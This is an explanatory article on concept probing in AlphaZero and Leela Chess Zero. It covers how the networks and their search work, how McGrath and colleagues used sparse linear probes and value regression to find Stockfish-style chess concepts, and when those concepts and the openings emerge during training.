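# Concept Probing in AlphaZero and Superhuman Chess Engines

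## AlphaZero, Leela and why researchers looked inside them

Concept probing is the study of whether ideas that people use, such as "this king is unsafe", correspond to anything in the numbers a neural network computes. Chess has become one of its main test cases. The game has centuries of written theory, and programs have beaten world champions since the 1990s. Since 2017, some of those programs have been neural networks that became superhuman without learning from human games. Researchers have concentrated on AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela, or LC0), an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. Since 2021 they have searched these networks for concepts familiar to chess players, traced when the concepts appear in training, and tried to extract ideas that players lack. How much this research proves depends partly on how the programs choose a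 move.

### Stockfish and hand-written knowledge

IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in 1997, and the strongest chess programs, or engines, kept its basic design for two decades. One part of the engine searches through moves and replies at enormous speed, and another scores the positions at the ends of those lines. In Stockfish, long the leading engine, programmers wrote the scoring part by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the DeepMind paper that introduced AlphaZero, describes how it worked. Stockfish turned each position into a list of features, such as how much material each side had, how freely the pieces could move, the pawn structure, the safety of the king, and whether a side still had both bishops. The developers gave each feature a weight, tuned partly by hand and partly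 automatically. Stockfish then multiplied each feature by its weight and added up the results to get the score.

Stockfish 8 matters most because its scoring terms gave researchers ready-made definitions of human chess concepts. For example, its "king safety" function gives a number for any position. Later versions add a small neural network to the scoring, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes, so they no longer offer such a clean list of concepts.

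### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero scores positions with a neural network, a large function whose adjustable numbers (parameters) come from training, instead of a hand-written formula. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the first study to look for human concepts in AlphaZero, describes the network's parts in detail.

The network's input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8 like the board. For the current position and each of the seven before it, twelve grids mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, and two more record repetitions. The other seven grids hold the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters. No grid explicitly encodes king safety or pawn structure.

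The trunk comes next: 20 residual blocks, one after another. Each block produces 256 numbers for every square, so 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 in all. These numbers are the activations, and the output of each block counts as one layer. After the first, a block copies the previous layer's activations, computes a correction from them, adds the two, and sets anything negative to zero:

z(new) = ReLU( z(old) + g(z(old)) )

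Here g is the correction, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Because of the copying, information that an early block computes can reach later blocks.

The trunk feeds two output heads. The policy head gives a probability to each of 73 move types from each of the 64 squares, most of them illegal in any given position. The value head gives the expected result as one number, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

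The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which selects the move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path through a tree of possible continuations. At every step it favours moves that have a high probability from the policy head, few visits so far, and a good average value in the positions that earlier simulations reached through them. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages. After a set number of simulations (800 a move in the training runs that McGrath and colleagues studied), the program chooses a move based on the visit counts, usually the one with the most visits.

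Training uses the same machinery. The program plays both sides of a game and stores, for each position, the search's distribution over moves, π, and the final result, z. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value v towards the game's actual result. The second pulls the policy p towards the moves the search visited, and the third keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. The search improves on the network's initial prediction, the network learns to predict the search's result, and the next search starts from a better prediction. The loop begins with random parameters and random play, and the only chess knowledge it uses is the rules.

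Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours. In a 100-game match at one minute a move, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while searching about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. McGrath and colleagues trained their version for a million steps and saved a copy, or checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. They later used these checkpoints to see when concepts appear during training.

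### A direction in activation space

Much of the later work refers to "directions" in a layer, which a simplified example can illustrate. If a layer held two activations instead of 16,384, every chess position would produce two numbers, which one could plot as a dot on a graph. One could plot a few thousand positions this way and colour a dot red wherever the player to move has both bishops. If the red dots gather towards the upper right, an arrow pointing that way is a direction associated with the bishop pair, and a dot's distance along the arrow indicates how strongly the position shows it.

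That distance is a weighted sum. With an arrow of (0.8, 0.6), a position whose activations are (3, 1) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0, and one at (0, 1) scores 0.6. With 16,384 axes, the sum has more terms but works the same way. Stockfish 8's score is also a weighted sum, but a programmer named every feature in it, while AlphaZero's activations have no labels. A linear probe, the main tool of the 2021 study, is a weighted sum of activations whose weights researchers fit to predict a concept. If the red dots are scattered across the sheet in a tangled pattern, no arrow will separate them from the rest, even though the activations may contain the information in another form.

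### Leela, the version anyone can open

Outside researchers cannot inspect AlphaZero's network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the published version of the 2021 study, say that sharing the code or the weights is technically infeasible. Researchers can study Leela Chess Zero instead. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, announced it as a chess adaptation of Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Go program Leela Zero. Its code is open source, and contributors' machines share the training. It is trained the same way as AlphaZero, including a policy head that learns to match the search's visit counts.

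Leela has used transformers, the architecture behind current language models, since 2022, as smatovic noted in the chess-programming forum post *Lc0 Blog Post*. A transformer represents its input as a list of tokens, each a set of numbers, and updates each token using information from the others. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a Leela network with 15 layers and 768 numbers per square, which makes about 49,000 activations per layer, compared with 16,384 in AlphaZero.

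### How strong the network is without its search

An Elo rating is a number that measures playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated D points higher should average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points a game, counting a draw as half a point. That is about 0.76 for a 200-point lead and 0.91 for a 400-point lead. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) put human players between roughly 500 and 3000, and add that the numbers vary between pools of players. Ratings are only comparable between people or programs that have played each other, directly or through common opponents.

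With search, the best engines are stronger than any human player. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an engine rating list from April 19, 2026, with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. Leela has finished ahead of Stockfish in several Top Chess Engine Championship events, including a knockout cup in which it beat Stockfish in the final.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one smaller self-play engine reaches 1,658 Elo without search, when it plays the policy head's first choice, and 3,251 when it runs 100,000 searches a move. For Leela, the best recent measurements come from Monroe and colleagues, who played 200 games between each pair of programs. They tested two ways of using a network alone. One plays the policy head's top move. The other evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best value, which is already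 a search one move deep.

| Player | How it chooses | Rating | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela transformer | Top policy move | 2374 ± 37 | Engine tournament |
| Leela transformer | Best value, one move ahead | 2466 ± 36 | Engine tournament |
| Older Leela convolutional network | Top policy move | 2096 ± 40 | Engine tournament |
| DeepMind's 2024 chess transformer | Best value, one move ahead | 2299 ± 36 | Engine tournament |
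| The same DeepMind transformer | Best value, one move ahead | 2895 | Online blitz against people |
| Leela, full engine | With search | 3444 | Engine rating list |

The ratings in the last two rows come from different pools from those in the first four, so they shouldn't be subtracted from one another. DeepMind's transformer, for example, has two ratings that differ by almost 600 points. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, use this gap to argue against calling such networks "grandmaster". They single out *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which dissects the Leela network rated 2374 in the table. By their account, the evidence against human opponents consists of online blitz and a five-game exhibition against a 2100-rated player, with nothing at classical time controls. "Master strength" seems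 the safer description. Miłosz and colleagues also trained the network further through self-play without search, which gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points. They warn that this was the best of many configurations and so probably overstates the method's benefit a little.

AlphaZero's network was weaker still without search, though the evidence is indirect. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that T30, an early Leela network with AlphaZero's convolutional architecture, scores about the same as AlphaZero on hard tactical puzzles when neither uses search. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) puts the raw policy of the transformer BT4 270 Elo above that of Leela's strongest convolutional network (278 in the table). Puzzle accuracy is not the same as playing strength, so the exact figure for AlphaZero is unknown, but it should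 be clearly below BT4's.

Most concept probing examines the network without the search. McGrath and colleagues state that AlphaZero is superhuman when search and network work together, and that they investigate only the network. They present this as a choice, made to study the intuitive side of chess rather than the calculation. The choice is reasonable, and the network still reflects the search to some extent, since training keeps pushing the policy head towards the search's conclusions. However, the move the policy head ranks first may not be the move AlphaZero would play. A concept that a probe finds in AlphaZero's trunk is part of the network's initial assessment of a position, and the probe does not detect what the search adds.

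### What people had learned from the games

Before anyone looked inside these networks, people studied their moves. The best-known example comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016 (the games are reprinted in *Learning to Play*, 2026). Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) treats that move as the standard example of knowledge that a machine had and people did not.

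In chess the main work of this kind was *Game Changer* (2019), in which Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan looked for patterns in AlphaZero's games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, takes an example from the book: AlphaZero's tendency to advance the pawns at the edges of the board, with moves like a4 and h4. Silver and colleagues had already found that AlphaZero arrived on its own at the twelve openings people play most often.

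All of this describes the system's output. A reader of the games can see that the h-pawn advances repeatedly, but not whether the network computes something like "space near the enemy king" or some quantity with no name in chess. The network and search also produce the moves together, so a reader cannot tell from the games which was responsible. Human analysts sort the games using human ideas, and Schut and colleagues argue that experts are most likely to miss patterns that fit no existing idea. Agreement on openings doesn't help much either, because two players can choose the same move for different reasons.

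### Why AlphaZero was a harder test

By 2021 there was some evidence that neural networks develop representations people can understand. Researchers had found single neurons in an image classifier that responded to snow or mountain tops, and traces of grammar inside language models. McGrath and colleagues saw two reasons why such findings might not carry over to other systems. First, these networks had all learned from data that people produced, and the classifiers were trained to sort images into human categories, so they may have held human concepts only because people had supplied them. Second, the networks were relatively simple, and none outperformed people.

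AlphaZero learned chess from its own games and plays better than any human, so neither training on human games nor human-level play would explain human concepts found inside it. The researchers who looked for such concepts argued that if AlphaZero had them, other systems probably would too. Later work on general models has to justify that inference separately. The researchers also wanted a quick first check for overlap with human ideas, because analyzing a superhuman system in detail is laborious and the check would help show whether the effort was likely to be worthwhile.

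The point about human data is stronger than the point about superhuman play, because it holds for the network with or without search. The full system is superhuman, but the network being probed is probably no better than a strong human player, judging by the ratings above. The introduction to the 2022 version repeats the point about human data but omits the one about superhuman play.

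## The 2021 search for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and their co-workers tested whether AlphaZero has human concepts by trying to predict those concepts from its activations. If a linear probe can predict Stockfish 8's king safety score from a layer's activations on positions it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information closely related to that score.

### Concepts as functions

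McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. For the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the player to move has both a dark-squared and a light-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as Stockfish's mobility score.

The broad concepts are Stockfish 8's scoring terms, which include threats, passed pawns and space, along with the total score. Many of these exist for White and for Black, and for different phases of the game. The researchers mainly used the difference between the two sides, adjusted for the phase:

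threats (total) = threats (White) − threats (Black)

AlphaZero's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so this difference has to change sign when Black is to move. The researchers also wrote 116 concepts of their own for more specific features, such as forks (one piece attacking two at once), pins (a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one), files that both sides' rooks contest, and many details of pawn structure.

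The researchers deliberately used an old version of Stockfish, Stockfish 8 from 2016. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* points out that this version was AlphaZero's opponent in the evaluation matches, and that Sadler and Regan based their book on games from those matches. The researchers could therefore compare what they found inside the network with what Sadler and Regan had noticed in its play. The choice also limits the results, because Stockfish's king safety score is a formula written by programmers and captures less than a strong player's sense of when a king is in danger.

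### The positions and the probes

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. They computed the concepts and activations for every position and removed duplicates so that the same opening positions would not appear in both the training and test data. For concepts with continuous values, they sampled 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for choosing settings and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that half the positions showed the concept. Some concepts are rare, and the smallest training set had 50,363 positions.

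Because the set of human positions is fixed, every layer and checkpoint is tested on the same positions, so a change in the score must come from the network. However, the positions were sampled individually rather than by game. A test position can therefore come from the same game as a training position, which may inflate the scores slightly.

Written out, the probe is

prediction = w·z + b

Here z is the list of a layer's activations, w holds one weight for each of them and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, the sum goes through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint, and left AlphaZero's own parameters unchanged. Fitting means finding the weights that minimise

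average of (prediction − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄| + |b|)

where c is the concept's true value. The first part measures the error. The second part is a penalty on the size of the weights, and it tends to push most of them to exactly zero, which is why McGrath and colleagues call the probes sparse. The strength of the penalty, λ, was 0.003, 0.006 or 0.01 for continuous concepts and 0.01 or 0.1 for yes-or-no concepts, whichever did best on the validation positions.

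Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights, fitted to at most 100,000 positions, could pick up accidental patterns. The researchers also wanted the penalty to keep the probe too simple to compute the concept itself, so that a good score would reflect structure in AlphaZero's activations. The penalty has drawbacks, though, and several of the results below depend on it.

### Scoring a probe

For continuous concepts the score is r², which compares the probe's errors on the test positions with the errors from always guessing the average:

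r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Suppose the test set had only four positions, and Stockfish's threat scores for them were 2, 0, −1 and 3, with a mean of 1.

| Position | Stockfish's value | Probe's prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
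| D | 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 1 | 10 |

The score is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. A probe that predicted 1 every time would score 0. If the probe had predicted 0.5 for position D, the squared errors would add up to 7 and the score would fall to 0.3. Because r² uses squared errors, a few large misses can lower the score a lot.

For yes-or-no concepts the score is

s = 2 × (share of correct answers) − 1

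so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 1. (The formula in the preprint leaves out the division by the number of positions, but the published description makes the intention clear.) The preprint presents this scaling as a way to compare the two kinds of concept directly. They aren't quite equivalent. A probe that gives the right yes or no in 90% of balanced cases has s = 0.8, but the r² of those same answers would be 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6. A score of 0.8 for "is the player in check?" is therefore less impressive than 0.8 for a continuous concept.

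### What a probe can show if the network adds no information

There is something odd about looking for concepts this way. Each concept is a function of the position, so the position already determines its value. A theorem called the data processing inequality makes the point general. If Z₁ depends on X, and Z₂ depends on X only through Z₁, then

I(X; Z₁) ≥ I(X; Z₂)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Processing can lose information and cannot create it. No layer of AlphaZero can hold more information about king safety than the board does.

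Processing can make information easier to use without adding any. McGrath and colleagues compare an image with an encrypted copy, which holds the same information but makes no sense to a person. For a chess example, let a be 1 if a side's only bishop stands on a dark square and 0 if it stands on a light one, and define b the same way for a certain pawn. The concept "the pawn is on the bishop's colour" is true when a and b are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum of a and b scores an r² of exactly zero, since neither number helps on its own. But a network layer can compute |a − b|, and the concept is one minus that number. A linear probe's r² would therefore rise from 0 to 1 across that layer, even though the layer added no information.

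*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formally defines this idea. The usable information in a set of activations is how much they improve the predictions of an observer limited to a certain family of functions. If the family is unrestricted, this equals mutual information. With linear functions and squared error, it equals r² times the concept's variance. This is because the best guess without the activations is the mean, whose average squared error is the variance, and the activations reduce that error to (1 − r²) times the variance. In the published version, McGrath and colleagues interpret their scores this way, as a measure of how much the network has done to make a concept available to a linear predictor.

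That interpretation depends on comparing the probes with suitable baselines. The most direct baseline is a probe on the network's raw input of 7,616 numbers. If it does as well as the probe on layer ten, the layers up to that point have not made the concept easier to predict. The second baseline is a probe on the untrained network, whose parameters are random. Its layers mix the input into 16,384 new numbers, and some concepts could by luck become easier to predict from them. Both baselines score low for many concepts, so the later gains on those concepts come from training.

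The researchers also replaced the concept with a random number for each position, and probes trained on this target scored zero everywhere. This control would reveal a leak between training and test data, but it gives little evidence about whether a probe computes the concept itself, because no probe, however powerful, can predict random numbers on new positions. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of an AlphaZero-style player for the board game Hex, used a more demanding control. It moved the cells of every board to new places under a consistent random scheme, trained new probes on the network's encoding of the scrambled boards to predict the original label, and reported how much better the ordinary probes did.

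### Which concepts appear, and in which layers

Most surprisingly, after 64,000 training steps, McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations at layer ten with an r² above 0.75. Many other concepts follow a similar pattern in the trained network. Prediction accuracy is low at the input, rises over the early layers and levels off, typically past layer ten. The researchers conclude that the network finishes the computation relevant to these concepts fairly early, and that later blocks either select moves or compute something not on their list of concepts.

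Over the first layers, the probes gradually get better at predicting concepts about threats, including whether the player to move is in check, whether that player can capture the enemy queen, and Stockfish's threat score. A plausible reason is that information can travel at most two squares within one block, so the network needs several blocks to combine information about a rook and a distant queen.

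Unlike the scores for the other concepts, the score for "could the opponent checkmate the player in one move?" keeps rising throughout the network. Answering this question correctly requires the network to represent the consequences of a move by the other side. The preprint concludes that training has built "at least a single-move lookahead" into the network, which would otherwise be the search's job. The 2022 version says only that the network arguably encodes some one-step planning. This caution seems right, because the result shows that information about the opponent's mating move is available but not whether the network works through the move or recognises typical mating patterns.

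Probes could easily predict either player's piece count from the input and from every layer, at any point in training, because the input grids mark every piece. The difference between the two counts became predictable only after training, and the score increased with depth. This was strange because the difference is also a weighted sum of the input, with a positive weight for each of the player's pieces and a negative one for each of the opponent's. A probe without a penalty could compute it exactly, but it would need hundreds of weights, which the penalty discourages. The researchers take the result as a sign that their probes can use only a limited part of the input, and that the trained network stores the difference in a more compact form.

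Some concepts never became predictable. The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop scored low even at its best layer, and a few other concepts stayed near zero throughout. A disproportionate share of these failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty on probe weights may be the cause, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe needs more weights to cover them. AlphaZero also may not compute these quantities at all. The scores can't distinguish between the two explanations, so the failures are weak evidence that the network lacks pawn concepts.

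The researchers repeated the whole analysis on a second AlphaZero training run and found stable results. Since nobody outside DeepMind can probe AlphaZero itself, the best independent check is *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023), which applied the same method to T30, the Leela network family with AlphaZero's architecture. Hammersborg and Strümke probed eight yes-or-no concepts, including check, mate threats and doubled pawns, plus a random control, at 12 points in the network's training. They found the results strikingly similar to AlphaZero's. They probed none of Stockfish's continuous scores, so their work does not test the 0.75 figure or the drop in later layers.

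### The drop in later layers

In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, material and imbalance peak at an early layer and then fall steeply. Imbalance is Stockfish's correction for the way particular pieces combine, such as a bonus for the bishop pair. (The published figure labels the imbalance panel "material score", apparently by mistake, since the text cites the same figure for imbalance.)

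McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use these quantities as intermediate steps and discard them once it has the result, or may keep them in a more complicated form that a weighted sum can't recover. Under either explanation, later blocks must be changing the activations that carry these quantities, because each block copies the previous activations and would otherwise preserve them.

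For imbalance, the evidence favours the first reading. In the published version, the researchers report that a probe cannot recover imbalance from the last layer of the trunk, which feeds the policy and value heads. When they tried to predict the value head's output from a handful of Stockfish concepts, imbalance received a weight close to zero. The network can discard information that plays little part in its output. This also fits Sadler and Regan's observation in their book that AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 treat imbalance differently.

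Material is harder to explain this way, because it is one of the best predictors of the value head's output, so the network must still use it in some form. The later layers may merge it into a general estimate of who is winning, so that it still affects the output but is no longer represented as a separate number.

The penalty suggests another explanation, which is compatible with both readings. An early layer might concentrate the threat score in a few activations, while a later layer spreads it over thousands. An unpenalised linear probe might then do equally well on both layers, but a sparse probe would do worse on the later one. The preprint raises this possibility to explain why Stockfish's threat score is harder to predict than specific threats such as a queen capture, but it applies to the late layers as well.

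*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that activations can hold a great deal of information about a quantity even when a linear probe can extract little of it. If a nonlinear probe recovered the threat score from layer twenty, that would show the network had not lost the information. But a flexible probe might find the positions of the pieces in the activations and calculate the threats itself, so its success would be weak evidence of what AlphaZero computes. Testing whether the network uses the information requires experiments that change the activations, which came later.

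Because of the drop, researchers who examined only AlphaZero's last layer, a common practice, would have missed threats and imbalance almost entirely.

### Where the probe disagreed with Stockfish

McGrath and colleagues checked whether a probe's errors had anything in common. They took the probe that predicts Stockfish's total score from layer ten of the fully trained network and computed its squared error on each test position. They then looked at the positions with errors above the 99.95th percentile, which would be about 15 out of 30,000.

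In 12 of these positions the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. This is unlikely to be chance. Even if White could take the queen in one position out of five, the probability of it being possible in all 12 would be about four in a billion. The researchers say this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and they didn't tune the cutoff.

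The explanation lies in how the two engines search. Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's queen and White can recapture. Counting the pieces on the board puts White a queen behind, even though White will be level after the next move. Stockfish's scoring formula can make this mistake without harm, because the search follows a series of captures through before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so a simulation can stop in the middle of an exchange, and the network has to give that position a sensible value.

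The probe's predictions then reflect what the network represents. In most positions no exchange is under way, so activations that take the next capture into account predict Stockfish's score well, and fitting gives them weight. In the rare position where a queen is about to be captured, the same activations predict a score that differs from Stockfish's. The published version presents this explanation as a hypothesis, but it fits the mate-threat result well, since both suggest that the network represents what can happen on the next move.

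In these 12 positions, the probe's accuracy is low because the network assesses the position better than Stockfish's formula does. A perfect r² for Stockfish's total score would mean that the layer also reproduced Stockfish's errors. The researchers add that this case is probably exceptional and that most of the probe's errors are likely to be failures of the probe itself.

### How the penalty can hide a concept

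McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a sparse probe fails to recover a concept that the network represents perfectly. In this case, one of the 256 grids of activations in a layer holds a 1 on the square of an enemy queen that the player can capture and a 0 on every other square. Adding up the grid's 64 numbers gives the concept "can capture the queen" exactly, but the probe needs 64 weights to do this, and each weight adds to the penalty.

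If p is the share of positions in which the queen is open to capture on a given square, the equation above gives a linear probe's best weight for that square, ignoring the constant b, as 1 − λ/(2p), or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.01, a square with p = 2% gets a weight of 0.75, and a square with p below 0.5% gets no weight. If the queen is open to capture in 10% of positions, spread evenly over the board, each square has p = 0.16%, so every weight is zero and so is the score.

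The score also depends on the size of the activations, which has nothing to do with chess. If the grid held a 10 instead of a 1, the weights could be a tenth as large and the penalty would matter a tenth as much. The real probes did well on queen captures, so AlphaZero presumably stores that concept in a form that is easier to probe than the hypothetical grid. There is no similar evidence for the pawn concepts.

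### Why no score proves that a concept is present

A fixed cutoff, such as r² above 0.7, can't determine whether a concept is present, for several reasons besides the penalty.

A probe can score well on a composite concept by recovering only one of its parts. If differences in material accounted for 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score, and the other terms were unrelated to material, a probe that recovered only material would score 0.75. AlphaZero's score of 0.75 therefore does not, on its own, show how much the layer reflects finer terms such as king safety or space. A network can also score low on a composite concept despite representing its parts. Stockfish's threat score combines the threats on the board with a programmer's opinion of how much each one matters, so a network that represented every threat but weighed them differently would get a low score, as would one that represented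 none.

The score also depends on which positions are in the test set. An average squared error of 1 gives an r² of 0.75 if the concept's variance is 4, and 0.5 if it is 2. The same probe, with the same errors, would score higher on one-sided games than on close ones.

Finally, a high score can be trivial, as with piece counts, which can be predicted directly from the network's input. McGrath and colleagues therefore conclude only that, if a concept counts as represented when a layer's activations predict it linearly, AlphaZero develops representations closely related to many human concepts. Changes in the score from the input to layer ten, or from the untrained network to the trained one, are more reliable evidence because the concept, test positions and fitting procedure stay the same. Even then, a probe detects only a correlation, so a good score can come from a quantity correlated with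 the concept rather than from the concept itself.

### Looking for patterns without a list of concepts

All the probes start from a concept that someone has already written down. The researchers also tried a method that doesn't, called non-negative matrix factorisation. The ReLU step in each block means that activations are never negative. The method arranges them in a large table Z and looks for two smaller tables, also without negative numbers, whose product is close to it:

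Z ≈ ΩF

Each row of F is a pattern of activations, called a factor, and Ω gives the amount of each factor in a given set of activations. Since no entry is negative, factors can't cancel each other out, which tends to produce patterns that match recognisable parts. A person then looks at where a factor is strong and tries to work out what it represents.

McGrath and colleagues found several factors that made sense to people and put an interactive display of all of them online. Most of the factors in the later layers remained unexplained. Probe scores had also levelled off or dropped in those layers, so roughly the last half of the trunk, which is closest to AlphaZero's choice of move, was still poorly understood.

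## When chess concepts appear during AlphaZero's training

McGrath and colleagues plotted each concept's probe scores as a surface, which they call a what–when–where plot, to show when the concept became readable during the million-step run. The horizontal axes are training step and layer, and the height is the probe's score. The two baselines from the previous section lie along the edges, with the untrained network at step 0 and the raw input at layer 0.

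For many concepts, probe scores stay low until about step 32,000, 3% of the way through the run, then rise quickly over the early layers. Scores in the later layers drop later in training. Stockfish's material score becomes harder to read from those layers after about 100,000 steps, and its threat score first becomes easier to read and then harder as AlphaZero gets stronger. A low score at step 1,000 therefore probably means the network has not computed the quantity yet, while a low score at step 1,000,000 may mean the network computed it in an earlier layer and no longer keeps it in a form the probe can read.

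### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts

The probes show when information about a concept becomes available, but not when it starts to matter for AlphaZero's assessment of who is winning. To study that, the researchers turned the procedure around. Their value regression takes the concept values as input and predicts the output of the value head, v:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

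The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1, the range of the value head. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each checkpoint by minimising the average absolute error on 100,000 positions. The regression doesn't use activations, so it treats the network as a black box.

In the first version, the concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens each player had. If the fitted weights were 0.2 for a pawn and 1.0 for a rook, the equation would predict a value of 0.20 for a player one pawn ahead, 0.76 for a player one rook ahead and 0.96 for a player two rooks ahead. Dividing the rook's weight by the pawn's makes a rook worth five pawns, which is what chess books teach beginners. AlphaZero's ratios settled close to the conventional values by about 128,000 training steps, although nobody had given it any piece values.

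The second version used six of Stockfish's scoring terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers divided each by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. No weight differed reliably from zero at the start of training. The weights for material and space did by step 2,000, and those for king safety, threats and mobility did only after step 8,000. These last three weights grew substantially from step 32,000 onwards, when many of the probe scores also jumped. Imbalance briefly had a small weight at about step 32,000.

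These dates come from the published article. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues dated the arrival of material to about 16,000 steps and that of the subtler concepts to about 32,000. Much of the difference is probably due to the criterion for arrival, because a weight can differ reliably from zero long before it is large. According to the published article, most of the learning about material happens between steps 10,000 and 30,000. It is therefore safe to conclude that material comes first, but dating it to step 2,000 depends on what counts as an arrival.

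The regression weights describe the value head's output and can mislead about how the network produces it. The concepts overlap, since a player with an extra queen usually has more mobility and more threats too, and the regression has to divide the weight among them. Some of the early weight on space may belong to something else that tends to accompany it. Mobility could also receive a weight even if the network never computes it, as long as the network computes something correlated with it. Comparing the weights with the probe scores helps, because a concept whose score and weight rise together is a better candidate for one the network uses than a concept for which only one rises.

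A single weight also averages over very different positions, so a weighted sum cannot capture that an exposed king matters much more while the queens are on the board. Dividing by a pawn weight close to zero also makes the piece values unstable early in training. The error bars cover three training runs with three samples of positions each. They measure how much the weights vary between runs and samples, not whether a weighted sum is the right description.

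### How the openings developed

In chess notation, which names each square by a letter and a number, 1. e4 means White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares, and 1. d4 is the same move with the queen's pawn. These are the two most popular first moves among human players.

For the first 25,000 steps, AlphaZero's policy head gave all 20 legal first moves roughly equal probability. Then 1. d4 and 1. e4 quickly became more likely, and 1. e4 went from one option among many to an established choice within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Black's replies to 1. e4 changed in the same period. Four of them (c5, c6, e5 and e6) together had 20% of the probability at first, as expected if all 20 replies were equally likely, and 80% by about step 60,000. After 1. e4 e5, the network adopted both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, then dropped 2. d4 almost as quickly. From step 60,000 on, the openings changed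 gradually over hundreds of thousands of steps.

*Learning to Play* describes a similar progression in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that also learned only from its own games. The program found standard corner sequences, known as joseki, starting with beginners' versions and moving on to advanced ones. After about ten more hours of training, it came to favour a better version of one sequence.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the openings changed when they did because the network had by then learned the concepts it needed to recognise a good opening, particularly material and mobility. This is plausible, since moves like 1. e4 and 1. d4 free the bishops and the queen. But the evidence is only that these changes happened at about the same time, when almost everything about the network was improving. A simpler reason for the 25,000-step delay may be that one good first move changes the likely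 result of a game only slightly, so the search can't separate good first moves from bad ones until the value head can detect small advantages. The researchers compare the burst of opening knowledge with the sudden appearance of certain abilities in language models.

### Comparison with human history

To compare AlphaZero with people, the researchers measured how varied the first moves were, using entropy:

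H = −Σ p·log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move. If all 20 moves are equally likely, H is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If everyone plays the same move, H is 0. The number 2^H gives a more intuitive version, namely how many equally likely moves would produce the same entropy.

| | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
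| Top-level human games, late 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps (average of three runs) | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |

The three runs in the preprint finished at 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits. AlphaZero therefore began with every option and narrowed them down, while people began almost exclusively with 1. e4 and added alternatives over the centuries. The researchers are unsure why. This may reflect a real difference between people and neural networks, or it may arise because the human record consists of games by relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's includes its games as a beginner.

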